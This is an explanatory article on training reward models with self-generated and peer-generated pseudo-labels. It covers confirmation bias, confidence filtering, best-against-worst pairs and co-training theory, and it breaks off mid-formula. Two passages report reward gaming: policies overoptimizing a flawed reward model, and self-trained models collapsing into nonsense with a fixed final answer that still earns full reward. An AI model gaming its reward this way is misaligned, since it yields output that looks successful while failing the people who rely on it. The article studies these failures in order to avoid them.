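# Can disagreeing reward models check each other's self-generated labels?

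## Reward models, self-generated labels and the ways one model can check another

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher the more people would like the response. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a procedure that turns a model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. People compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and another language model, the policy, learns to write responses that score well. Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so developers also train reward models on pseudo-labels, labels that a model has produced. A reward model that trains on its own pseudo-labels can reinforce its mistakes (confirmation bias). Researchers have therefore tried having several reward models check labels for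 one another, in the hope that their mistakes differ.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry formula

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the better response. HH-RLHF, a public set of about 160,000 pairs from the AI company Anthropic, contains the prompt "Do you approve of me littering?" The response labeled as better expresses disapproval and recommends a bin, while the other expresses indifference.

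A label records only which response won, so training needs a rule that connects scores with wins. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, give it in this form, where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses and r is the score:

P(y₂ beats y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the labeled winner, and training adjusts the model to lower the average loss.

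Suppose a reward model gives the disapproving response 1.2 and the indifferent one −0.8. The gap is 2, the probability that the disapproving response wins is σ(2) = 0.88, and the loss is −ln 0.88 = 0.13. If a labeler had marked the indifferent response as the winner by mistake, the same scores would give the labeled winner a probability of 0.12 and a loss of 2.13. During training, each pair pushes on the score gap with a strength of one minus the probability of the labeled winner. The correct label therefore pushes with a strength of 0.12, and the flipped label pushes in the opposite direction with a strength of 0.88. In this example, where the model already ranks the pair correctly, the wrong label pushes about seven times as hard as the right one would. Several filtering methods use the high loss to detect such labels.

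### How a policy uses the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. The policy doesn't change, but the returned responses come from a different distribution than the policy's own. Researchers measure this shift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the returned responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's new probability and its old one. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is at most ln n − (n−1)/n, or 1.84 for 16 samples and 3.17 for 64.

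Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers usually maximize the average score minus a penalty, which is λ times the KL divergence from the starting model. A larger λ keeps the policy closer to that model. The penalty limits how far the policy can move to exploit an error in the reward model but, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out, does not correct the error.

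Overoptimization means raising a reward model's score past the point where true quality stops rising or starts to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it under both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, using a separate "gold" reward model as a stand-in for true quality. A systematic error, such as favoring long answers, is worse than its share of the training pairs suggests, because optimization moves the policy toward the responses that the error favors.

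### Why developers want labels from models

The plainest reason to use labels from a model is price. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) put the cost of labeling a pair of summaries at $0.67 for a person and $0.06 for a language model. The gap has since widened. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at $1 or more, sometimes over $10, and the price of an AI label at less than a cent. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes 40 million preference pairs that people and models curated together. At a dollar each, human labels for all of them would cost $40 million.

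Unlabeled pairs, by contrast, are easy to produce, since a language model can write any number of responses. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) first trains a reward model on a small labeled set, then uses it to label a large unlabeled set. The method keeps the pseudo-labels to which the model assigns a probability of at least 0.8, adds them to the human labels, trains again, and repeats.

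AI labels match human labels more often in some tests than in others. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare six chatbots' answers to 80 questions. Excluding ties, the language model GPT-4 agreed with a person 85 percent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. But on 155,577 pairs from public chatbot comparisons, the AI labels in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) matched the human label only 68 percent of the time, though some of the mismatches will be due to human error.

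The RLHF textbook describes synthetic preference data as "low-noise and high-bias". A single AI judge is more consistent than a crowd of people, but it tends to repeat the same errors, so collecting more of its labels does not average the errors out. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) reports a result that fits this account. Training on synthetic preference data produced high win rates at a small fraction of the cost of human data, but adding more of it soon stopped helping. The experiment used a generator of only 8 billion parameters, and gains from a stronger one might level off later.

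### How noisy are human labels?

The other reason for using models is that human labels contain mistakes. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) introduce Collaborative Reward Modeling, in which two reward models select training pairs for each other. They motivate it by stating that 20 to 40 percent of preference pairs in open datasets may be corrupted. They cite three papers for this figure, but it is less well supported than it appears.

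*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) discusses noise in general terms and reports no rate. The range comes from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024). They collected it from earlier work and mixed three quantities: disagreement among people, disagreement between AI judges and people, and the error rates of trained reward models. The only entry for human labels is a rate of 19 to 37 percent, which they attribute to crowd workers in the study by Zheng and colleagues.

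Zheng's labelers, though, were the 58 graduate students and other skilled people. They agreed with each other 81 percent of the time without ties and 63 percent with ties, so the two numbers are their disagreement rates, 19 and 37 percent. A disagreement rate is different from an error rate. If two labelers err independently and equally often, a disagreement rate of 19 percent implies that each is wrong on about 11 percent of pairs.

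Studies of particular datasets give better evidence. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, with the pairs in a different order each time. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average of the ten models scored the labeled loser higher, even though all ten had trained on that label. Flipping the labels on the worst fifth of the data made reward models trained on those pairs more accurate. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that flags probable label errors, on five open datasets. It flagged 1.4 percent of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6 percent of HelpSteer, 6.1 percent of UltraFeedback, 39 percent of HH-RLHF and 48 percent of SHP. So 20 to 40 percent is a fair guess for HH-RLHF but far too high for some other datasets.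 Both methods also count a label as an error when a trained model gives it a low probability, so they already assume that models can tell wrong labels from right ones.

Some disputed labels reflect differences in preference rather than mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too long. No check can correct such a label, because no single label is right for both users.

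Labeling errors harm the policies trained on those labels. Gao and colleagues treated a reward model's labels as correct, added errors at rates from 5 to 50 percent, and trained small policies on the result. Below 30 percent noise, adding ten points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points; above 40 percent, it lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. The kind of noise made no significant difference, but they tested only random noise: chance flips, flips that were more likely when the two responses were close in quality, and random error in the scores. None of these consistently favored one sort of response, as a biased judge's mistakes do.

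### Four ways to use a second model

Researchers have used a second reward model in at least four ways, and often don't distinguish between them. The following example uses two reward models, A and B, and four pairs from HH-RLHF that Zhang and colleagues print in their appendix. The first is the littering pair above. In the second, a user asks what "antisocial" means, and the label favors a reply that misunderstands the question over one that defines the word. In the third, a user wants a dog to stop barking at night, and the label favors advice on calming the dog over advice to cover one's ears. In the fourth, a user asks where to hide evidence, and the label favors tips over a refusal. The example assumes that the labels on the antisocial and evidence pairs are wrong.

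The scores below are hypothetical. Each gap is the score of the truly better response minus that of the worse one, so a positive gap means the model ranks the pair correctly.

| Pair | Label in the data | A's gap | B's gap | Average gap | A's loss on the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Littering | right | +2.0 | +1.0 | +1.50 | 0.13 |
| Antisocial | wrong | +1.5 | −1.2 | +0.15 | 1.70 |
| Barking | right | −1.0 | +1.4 | +0.20 | 1.31 |
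| Evidence | wrong | −2.0 | −1.6 | −1.80 | 0.13 |

Averaging the scores of A and B makes them an ensemble. In this example, the average ranks three pairs correctly but misranks the evidence pair, as both models do. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, build such ensembles from five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues also try the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation, which lowers the score where the models disagree. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the gap between two scores, so each model can add its own constant to every score for a prompt, which would make a median meaningless. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues add a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores of a pair toward a sum of zero. Ensembling does not use A's scores to change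 B or B's training labels.

In cross-filtering, A selects which of the existing labels B trains on, but cannot change or add labels. Collaborative Reward Modeling works this way. For each batch, A computes its loss on every labeled pair and passes B the 70 or 80 percent with the lowest loss, while B does the same for A. If A keeps three of the four pairs in the table, it drops the antisocial pair, which removes a wrong label from B's training data. If B had filtered its own data, it would have dropped the littering pair and kept both wrong labels, since its scores agree with them. The other wrong label, on the evidence pair, gets through A's filter with a loss of only 0.13. If A kept just two pairs, it would also drop the barking pair, whose label is right.

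Cross-labeling passes more from one model to the other. A labels pairs, which may have been unlabeled, and B trains on those labels. A's label on the antisocial pair is right and corrects B, but its label on the barking pair is wrong and would teach B a new mistake. A confidence threshold can help. The 0.8 threshold that He and colleagues use for self-training would remove A's label on the barking pair, to which A assigns a probability of only 0.73, but it would keep the wrong label on the evidence pair, which has a probability of 0.88. Training a reward model on an AI judge's verdicts is the one-way version of cross-labeling, in which the reward model never labels anything for the judge.

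The remaining option is to send disputed pairs to a person. A and B rank the antisocial and barking pairs differently, so a person labels those two, and both models can train on the answers. The person never sees the evidence pair, because A and B agree on it. The only information that passes from A to B is that their rankings differ. The label comes from an anchor, a measure of quality from outside the group of models. Shen and colleagues use a similar method to evaluate policies, with one judge instead of two models. They show GPT-4 each pair of responses in both orders, and if its verdict changes with the order or is a tie, three people decide by majority.

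How many wrong labels A can remove from B's training data depends on which pairs A misranks, as well as how many. Suppose that 25 percent of the labels are wrong, that A ranks 70 percent of pairs correctly (the reward models of Coste and colleagues reach 60 to 75 percent), and that B trains only on pairs where A's ranking matches the label. If A errs equally often on rightly and wrongly labeled pairs, B receives 60 percent of the data, and the share of wrong labels falls from 25 percent to 12.5 percent. If A misranks every wrongly labeled pair, as it might after training on those same labels, the filter removes only correct labels, and the share of wrong labels rises to about 26 percent. A is equally accurate in both cases, so which wrong labels it can remove can't be determined from its accuracy alone.

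## Confirmation bias when a reward model trains on its own labels

A model that trains on its own predictions can overfit to the wrong ones, grow more confident in them and become harder to correct. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues call this confirmation bias and measure it in image classifiers (*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, 2019). They gave a network 4,000 labeled photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset, and let it label the rest itself. It misclassified 11.4 percent of a validation set. They then used mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels to make it less confident, and the error fell to 7.2 percent. With only 500 labeled photographs, the error was still 32.1 percent with mixup, so they also put a minimum number of correctly labeled images in every training batch.

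### Why a pair can't correct its own label

In a reward model, the bias follows from the Bradley-Terry loss. Let g be a pair's gap, which is positive if the model ranks the pair correctly and negative if it doesn't. The pseudo-label favors whichever response scores higher, so in both cases the labeled winner leads by |g|, which gives

L = −ln σ(|g|), dL/d|g| = −σ(−|g|)

The derivative is negative for every gap, so a training step on the pair always extends the lead of the higher-scored response. For a misranked pair with a gap of −2, a correct human label would push the gap up with a strength of 0.88, while the pseudo-label pushes it down with a strength of 0.12. The pseudo-label's push weakens as the lead grows. Using the model's own probability as a soft label doesn't help, because the gradient is then zero at the moment of labeling.

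A mistake can still disappear, because all pairs share the model's parameters and a step on one pair moves the gaps of others. For a small step of size η, the gap of pair i changes by about

Δgᵢ = η Σⱼ sⱼ σ(−|gⱼ|) Kᵢⱼ

where sⱼ is +1 if the pseudo-label on pair j is right and −1 if it is wrong. Kᵢⱼ is the inner product of the gradients of the two gaps, and it measures how strongly training on pair j moves pair i. The pair's own term contains Kᵢᵢ, a squared length, which can't be negative. That term can only reinforce the existing ranking, so any correction has to come from other pairs.

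Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to a response's score for each point of quality and 1 for each hundred words. Training adjusts these two weights with a step size of 0.1. The last column below shows how one step affects the pair whose better answer is shorter.

| The better answer is | Gap | Pseudo-label | Probability of the pseudo-label | Change in the short-answer pair's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
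| 1 point better, 100 words shorter | −0.5 | wrong | 0.62 | −0.076 |
| 1 point better, 100 words longer | +1.5 | right | 0.82 | 0 |
| 3 points better, same length | +1.5 | right | 0.82 | +0.055 |

Training on the model's own label for the short-answer pair moves that pair's gap from −0.5 to −0.58, whereas a human label would have moved it to −0.38. The pair with the longer better answer raises both weights equally, so the mistake doesn't change. Only the same-length pair helps, because it raises the weight on quality alone. One step on all three pairs lowers the gap by 0.021, which makes the mistake slightly worse.

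In a real batch, the pair's own gradient causes only a small part of the change in the model's output on that pair. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured this effect in language models that learn to solve math problems from pseudo-labels. With batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that problem. In one batch, 76 problems had wrong pseudo-labels, but the update from the whole batch still made correct answers more likely on 82 percent of them.

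The more alike the mistakes are, the less the rest of the batch helps. When Wilson and colleagues flipped up to 30 percent of correct labels at random, the update kept its direction. At 30 percent, the expected update shrank to 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 40 percent of its original size. When they flipped the same share by a rule based on length, the update lost its direction. A reward model's preference for long answers is such a rule. The experiments trained policies rather than reward models, but the argument requires only shared parameters, which both have.

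### Keeping only the confident labels

In each round of Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling, He and colleagues keep only the pairs whose pseudo-labels have a probability of at least 0.8 and add them to the human-labeled pairs. They write that keeping every pair would produce a model no better than the initial one. The model already ranks each pair as its pseudo-label does, so it can lower the loss by scaling up all its scores without changing any ranking. This is also true of the confident pairs, so the benefit of a threshold must come from the excluded pairs, whose rankings can change while the model trains on the others.

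A confidence threshold removes mistakes only where the model is less confident when it is wrong. In the example above, a threshold of 0.8 drops the short-answer pair, whose wrong label has a probability of 0.62. After 19 steps on the same-length pair alone, the model ranks the short-answer pair correctly. But if the weight on length had started at 2 instead of 1, the wrong label would have had a probability of 0.82 and passed the threshold.

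He and colleagues checked this with calibration curves, which plot how often predictions at each confidence level are right. Their 2-billion-parameter model was somewhat underconfident before self-training and well calibrated after three rounds. This is good evidence that the threshold worked on average, but the confident labels could still share a mistake. If labels at 0.82 confidence are right 82 percent of the time, the wrong 18 percent could all favor the longer answer.

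They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The numbers are the percentages of these pairs that the models ranked correctly. One category, Chat Hard, tends to reward shorter answers, according to earlier work they cite.

| Model | Human-labeled pairs | Average: before → after three rounds | Average with all labels | Chat Hard: before → after three rounds | Chat Hard with all labels |
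|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 175,000 | 52.4 → 62.5 | 65.8 | 36.0 → 35.7 | 37.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 43,750 | 68.8 → 84.2 | 86.2 | 40.8 → 59.2 | 65.4 |
| PairRM (0.4B) | 0 | 58.0 → 70.1 | – | 53.3 → 43.0 | – |

Llama3-8B came within about two points of full supervision with a sixteenth of the labels, but the Chat Hard scores are more informative about confirmation bias. He and colleagues attribute Gemma's low score to a conflict between the length preferences of two test categories, which a small model struggles to satisfy together. The score had already dropped from 50 to 36 during training on human labels, and training on all the labels gave almost the same result, so self-training preserved the weakness rather than causing it. PairRM, a small model built for comparing responses, lost ten points during self-training alone, as one would expect if self-training was reinforcing a bias,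 although He and colleagues didn't test whether length was the reason. Llama3-8B's Chat Hard score rose by 18 points, apparently because the confident pairs corrected the others.

*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that changes the filter as training proceeds. The method starts from 15 percent of the human labels. In the early rounds it keeps pairs where the model scores one response above 0.55 and the other below 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. Later it keeps pairs whose scores differ by more than a set margin, even if both responses look good or both look bad. On HH-RLHF, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 56.9 to 68.6 percent, compared with 70.5 percent with all the human labels. The first round brought the largest gain, 4.5 points on average across the experiments. The second round added more pairs of the same easy kind, which help little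 once a model separates clear cases well. It brought the smallest gain on average and lowered accuracy in one case.

Huang and colleagues also offer a proof that accuracy never falls from one round to the next. It assumes that, in every round, more than half of the confident labels are right. That assumption is too weak, because a model that ranks 70 percent of pairs correctly could easily get worse if it trains on its confident labels and only 60 percent of them are right. The proof also assumes that retraining reinforces correct predictions, which confirmation bias puts in doubt.

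### Best against worst

Another way to get reliable pseudo-labels is to choose pairs that are easy to label. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) generates 64 responses to a prompt with the policy, takes the ones a reward model scores highest and lowest, and adds that pair to the training data with the highest-scoring response as the winner. The paper compares this with naive self-training, in which the policy generates only two responses per prompt and the reward model labels every such pair. The task was summarizing Reddit posts, and half of the available human labels served as the starting data.

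| Training data | Accuracy on human labels | Win rate of best-of-64 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus two random responses, labeled by the model | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus best response against a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus best response against worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

The win rate is the share of prompts on which a separate rating model preferred the chosen summary to an ordinary one from the policy. Naive self-training lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. This loss is small, but the gradient argument predicts a loss when the model trains on its doubtful labels as well as its safe ones. Training on the best-against-worst pairs raised accuracy by 1.6 points.

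Some of that gain may come from a better labeler. In Pace and colleagues' main setup, the model that chose the pairs read both summaries at once and was 72.5 percent accurate, while the model they trained scored each summary separately. The trained model reached the same accuracy, so it may have learned more from a stronger model than from itself.

Pace and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples grows, a best-against-worst label is right with probability at least 1 − 2ε, where ε is the largest error in the reward model's probability on any pair. This guarantees very little for a model with a systematic bias. If people prefer the shorter of two answers 80 percent of the time and the model gives that preference a probability of 0.38, then ε is at least 0.42 and the guaranteed accuracy is at most 16 percent. Sampling more responses could make the labels less accurate, since a model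 that favors length would tend to pick the longest response as the best and the shortest as the worst. Pace and colleagues warn that using many samples could exploit flaws in the labeling model, but they saw no decline with up to 64. They found smaller gains where the starting model was less accurate.

Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling, Self-Evolved Reward Learning and West-of-N all date from 2024 and started from much weaker language models than today's, so the size of their gains may not carry over to current reward models.

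### Majority votes and collapse

A language model can also label its own work by voting. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues tested this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). They had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 solutions to each math problem, took the most common final answer as the label, and rewarded the solutions that reached it. On two of three training sets, this worked as well as training with correct answers. On the third and hardest, DAPO, accuracy on test problems at first rose as fast as it did with correct answers, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed while the reward kept climbing. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost any problem.

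As with a preference pair, training on self-generated labels can reinforce a model's existing answer to a single problem, even if that answer is wrong. A proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not it is correct. Across many problems, a model can agree with itself even more easily by giving every problem the same answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) prints two examples from a model trained on science questions. The model's reasoning reaches the correct 68.4 grams for a question about a sugar solution and the correct formula for one about a spinning wheel, but it gives 0 as the final answer to both and earns full reward each time.

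A reward model could collapse in a similar way. If it reads two responses together, it could always choose the first and would then agree perfectly with its own labels. A model that scores each response separately can't use their order, but it could rank every pair by length.

Shafayat and colleagues found three remedies. The first was to stop training at the peak, which they located using correct answers for 1 percent of the DAPO problems. The second was to train on only the easiest third of the problems, which worked even when they picked these by how often the model's answers agreed, a method that requires no correct answers. The third was to take all the labels from the original model before training began. This kept training stable, because the model could no longer raise its reward by changing what counted as correct, and it worked about as well as updating the labels. However, fixed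 labels also preserve all of the original model's mistakes.

### What agreement with an earlier self reveals

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a method from Baidu, falls between fixed labels and labels that follow the current model. It trains a generative reward model, which writes a critique of two responses before naming the better one. The model judges each pair eight times, and each verdict counts as +1 for one response or −1 for the other. ConsistRM averages these verdicts, adds the average of the pair's labels from earlier rounds, and uses the sign of the sum as the new label. For example, if five of the eight verdicts favor response A, the current average is 0.25 in A's favor. If the earlier labels average 0.5 in B's favor, the new label is B. If the sum is zero, the model gets no reward for that pair in that round. Critiques also receive a small bonus if they resemble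 the model's other critiques of the same pair.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 73.5 percent on five benchmarks. It scored 70.9 percent before training, 71.7 percent after training on majority votes alone, and 72.5 percent after the same kind of training with human labels. Removing the memory of earlier labels hurt the most, lowering the average to 70.4 percent, below the model's score before training. The accuracy of the pseudo-labels rose from 80.3 to 91.5 percent during training, so the number of wrong labels fell by more than half. A pair's label can't correct itself, so most of that improvement must have come from other pairs.

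Liang and colleagues describe the method as free of human labels, but they used human labels to choose the training data, removing every pair on which all eight of the model's verdicts matched the human label. The remaining pairs were harder and included all those on which all eight verdicts were wrong.

The memory also makes consistent mistakes harder to undo. If every earlier label on a pair favored the same response, their average is 1, and even eight verdicts for the other response only bring the sum to zero, so the label can't reverse until a later round.

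Agreement across repeated verdicts shows which verdicts are unstable. If a model picks the wrong response 30 percent of the time on some pair, the majority of eight verdicts is wrong only 6 percent of the time, with a tie in another 14 percent. On a pair where the model is wrong 90 percent of the time, the majority is wrong 99.5 percent of the time. Voting therefore removes most occasional mistakes but makes habitual ones nearly certain. A reward model that outputs a single number gives the same score every time, so only changes between training rounds can expose a doubtful label.

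In their survey of such methods, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) conclude that a reward becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence. Rewording the question can provide somewhat more independent evidence from a single model. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares a model's answers to a math problem with its answers to a reworded version. Training on ordinary majority votes led to sharp declines in three Qwen models, while the accuracy of the labels checked across wordings stayed stable. Rewording can expose a mistake caused by the problem's phrasing, but not a misconception that produces the same wrong answer to both versions.

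## Independent views and why a peer's label can teach something new

A reworded question still contains most of what misled the model the first time. A second model is more likely to correct the mistake if it bases its label on different evidence. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, analyzed when this helps. They used the example of university web pages, which have two views, the text on the page and the text of the links that point to it. In co-training, a separate classifier learns from each view and labels examples for the other. If a link reads "my advisor", the link classifier can label the page it points to as a faculty page, and the page classifier can then learn which words faculty pages contain.

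Blum and Mitchell assume that each view is sufficient, meaning that a perfect classifier could work from that view alone. They also assume that the views are conditionally independent, meaning that among pages with the same true label, the words on a page give no information about the words in the links to it. Independence seems plausible at first because different people usually write a page and the links to it.

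### The web-page experiment

The task was to find course home pages among 1,051 pages from four computer science departments. In each of five runs, Blum and Mitchell set aside 263 pages for testing and started with 12 labeled pages, of which three were course pages. The algorithm then repeated these steps 30 times:

1. Train one classifier on the page text of the labeled pages and another on the link text.
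2. From a random pool of 75 unlabeled pages, let each classifier pick the page it most confidently labels as a course page and the three it most confidently labels as something else.
3. Add these pages to the labeled set, with the labels from the classifier that picked them.
4. Refill the pool.

The table gives the average test error in percent. The combined classifier multiplies the probabilities from the other two.

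| Classifier | Trained on the 12 labels | After co-training |
|---|---|---|
| Page text | 12.9 | 6.2 |
| Link text | 12.4 | 11.6 |
| Combined | 11.1 | 5.0 |

Co-training halved the page classifier's error but lowered the link classifier's by only 0.8 percentage points, or about two pages in a test set of 263. Blum and Mitchell suggest that links contain too few words for an accurate classifier. So a model with a poor view can apparently supply useful labels even when it gains little from its peer's labels.

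The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the second view. Both classifiers trained on the same growing set, which included their own labels, and they were compared only with classifiers trained on 12 pages. Wang and Zhou (2017) point out in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* that many later algorithms pass a classifier's labels only to its peer, which reduces the risk of overfitting. Nigam and Ghani (2000) found in *Analyzing the Effectiveness and Applicability of Co-training* that methods that use a natural, independent split of the features worked better than methods that ignore it. When the data had no natural split, an artificial one sometimes helped too.

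### How a peer's mistakes become random noise

Blum and Mitchell's main theorem explains how a learner can become more accurate than the peer that labels its data. The peer's view is x₁ and the learner's view is x₂. The peer mislabels a share α of the truly positive examples and a share β of the truly negative ones.

Whether the peer mislabels a positive example depends on x₁, which under conditional independence is unrelated to x₂ among the positives. To the learner, the mislabeled positives therefore look just like the correctly labeled ones. The same is true of the negatives. The learner's training data thus have the same distribution as if the correct labels had been flipped at random, at rates α and β.

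A learner can recover from random flips when α + β is less than 1, because the peer's labels are then positively correlated with the true ones. The learner also needs enough labels, a method that tolerates random noise, and a view x₂ from which the right label can be predicted. When α + β is exactly 1, the peer is equally likely to label positive and negative examples as positive, so its labels contain no information.

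Even a crude rule meets the condition. Let p be the share of examples that are truly positive, c the share that the peer labels positive, and q the share of those labels that are right. Then

α + β = 1 − c(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

The sum is below 1 whenever q is greater than p. In the web-page data, 22 percent of pages are course pages. Suppose the word "handouts" appears on 10 percent of all pages, and 70 percent of those are course pages. A peer that labels a page positive only if it contains this word misses 68 percent of course pages and wrongly labels 4 percent of other pages as positive. These error rates sum to 0.72, so the learner can still use the labels.

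Simply fitting this peer's labels doesn't work, because calling every page negative contradicts only 10 percent of them, while the correct answers contradict 18 percent. Blum and Mitchell's proof solves this by flipping some labels at random until the error rates on positive and negative pages are equal. Here, turning 39 percent of the negative labels positive lowers the error rate on positive pages from 68 to about 41 percent and raises the rate on negative pages from 4 to about 41 percent. The correct answers then contradict 41 percent of the labels and the all-negative rule contradicts 45 percent, so the correct answers fit best.

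Preference pairs don't need this correction if the two responses appear in random order. Let "positive" mean that the first response is better. A peer that is right on 70 percent of pairs and doesn't favor either position has α = β = 0.3, so the rates sum to 0.6. In the standard formula that Wang and Zhou use, the number of labels needed is proportional to 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the common error rate. Training on this peer's labels therefore takes 1/(1 − 0.6)² = 6.25 times as many labels as training on correct ones. The average push toward the right answer shrinks to 40 percent of its size, as it did under random flips in Wilson and colleagues' experiments, but averaging over more labels makes up for the weaker signal.

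Even 6.25 AI labels cost far less than one human label, but the number needed to match one human label rises quickly as the peer becomes less accurate. It is 1.6 for a peer that is 90 percent accurate, 25 at 60 percent and 100 at 55 percent.

The theorem implies that if the views really were conditionally independent, a slightly useful rule and a supply of unlabeled pages would be enough to learn the task almost perfectly. Blum and Mitchell consider this result so strong that it casts doubt on the assumption, which they call "not really so plausible after all", even for pages and links.

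### When the learner can detect the cause of a mistake

Now suppose the peer tends to prefer longer responses, and the learner can also tell which response is longer. The better response is longer in half of the pairs and shorter in the other half. The table shows three peers with the same overall accuracy. The last column gives the accuracy that a flexible learner would approach with unlimited labels if the peer's mistakes depended only on whether the better response was longer.

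| Peer's accuracy when the better response is longer | Peer's accuracy when it is shorter | Peer's overall accuracy | Learner's eventual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| 85% | 55% | 70% | 100% |
| 95% | 45% | 70% | 50% |

The learner can tell the two groups of pairs apart, so within each group it settles on the answer that the peer gives most often. The first peer's mistakes are unrelated to length, and the learner averages them out. The second peer has a length bias but is still right more often than not in both groups, so the learner can overcome the bias with enough labels. By the same formula, pairs in which the shorter response is better need about 100 times as many labels as they would if the labels were correct.

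The third peer mislabels most pairs whose better response is shorter. The learner therefore always chooses the longer response, getting all of these pairs wrong and all of the others right. Its accuracy ends up at 50 percent, well below the peer's, and more labels only reinforce the length rule.

If the learner's view left out length, the third peer would be as useful as the first. The learner could not tell the two groups apart, so the peer's bias would act as random noise in labels that are right 70 percent of the time across both groups. A peer's bias is therefore most harmful when the learner can detect the feature that causes it. Such a learner needs the peer to be right more than half the time in every group of pairs that the feature separates. The same applies to biases toward formatting, flattery or a confident tone.

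### What agreement reveals without any labels

Conditional independence also makes it possible to estimate accuracy without knowing any right answers. *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, 2001) starts from the information-theoretic observation that if two views are related only through the true label, two models that use different views can agree often only by learning something about that label.

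Their theorem turns this into a bound. Take the examples that model 2 labels positive, and let d be the share of these that model 1 labels negative. With two possible labels and a very large sample, the bound follows in three steps:

1. At least 1 − 2d of these examples must be truly positive.
2. Given the truth, model 1's mistakes are unrelated to model 2's label. Model 1 therefore errs on the truly positive examples in this group at the same rate as on truly positive examples in general.
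3. That error rate times 1 − 2d can't exceed d, so the error rate is at most d/(1 − 2d).

If the models disagree on 10 percent of examples, model 1's error rate is at most 12.5 percent. The bound weakens quickly for less accurate models. Two independent reward models that are each right on 70 percent of pairs disagree on 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42 percent of them, so the bound exceeds 100 percent and is uninformative.

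All of this holds only up to swapping the labels, because two models that have every label reversed agree just as often as two that have them right. If two independent models have the same error rate e, they disagree on a share 2e(1 − e) of pairs, so a disagreement rate of 42 percent fits an error rate of either 30 or 70 percent. A few true labels are usually enough to tell which. Here, checking whether a model gets most of 25 correctly labeled pairs right would identify the correct rate about 98 percent of the time. Dasgupta and colleagues likewise use unlabeled data to find rules that agree, and a small labeled set to determine what the rules' outputs mean.

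The bound also covers models that abstain on some examples, and limits their error on the examples they do label. This is some justification for keeping only confident pseudo-labels, but the justification depends on independence, which Dasgupta and colleagues call "at best only approximately true in practice".

Without independence, agreement can be badly misleading. Two reward models that always prefer the longer response never disagree, so the formula's bound on their error rate is zero. If the longer response is better in 70 percent of pairs, they are wrong on 30 percent. A check against 25 human labels would rule out reversed labels, but it would also show the models getting about seven or eight pairs wrong, far too many for an error rate near zero. Comparing the measured error with the bound, instead of only checking for reversed labels, can therefore detect a shared bias of this size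 with just 25 human labels.

### Weaker forms of independence

Later work showed that co-training can succeed with less than full independence. Abney (2002), in *Bootstrapping*, replaced it with weak dependence. Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, state the condition as follows. Let S₁ be any set of values that the first view can take, and S₂ any set for the second. Among the positive examples, there must be some κ > 0 for which

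P(S₂ | S₁) ≥ κ P(S₂)

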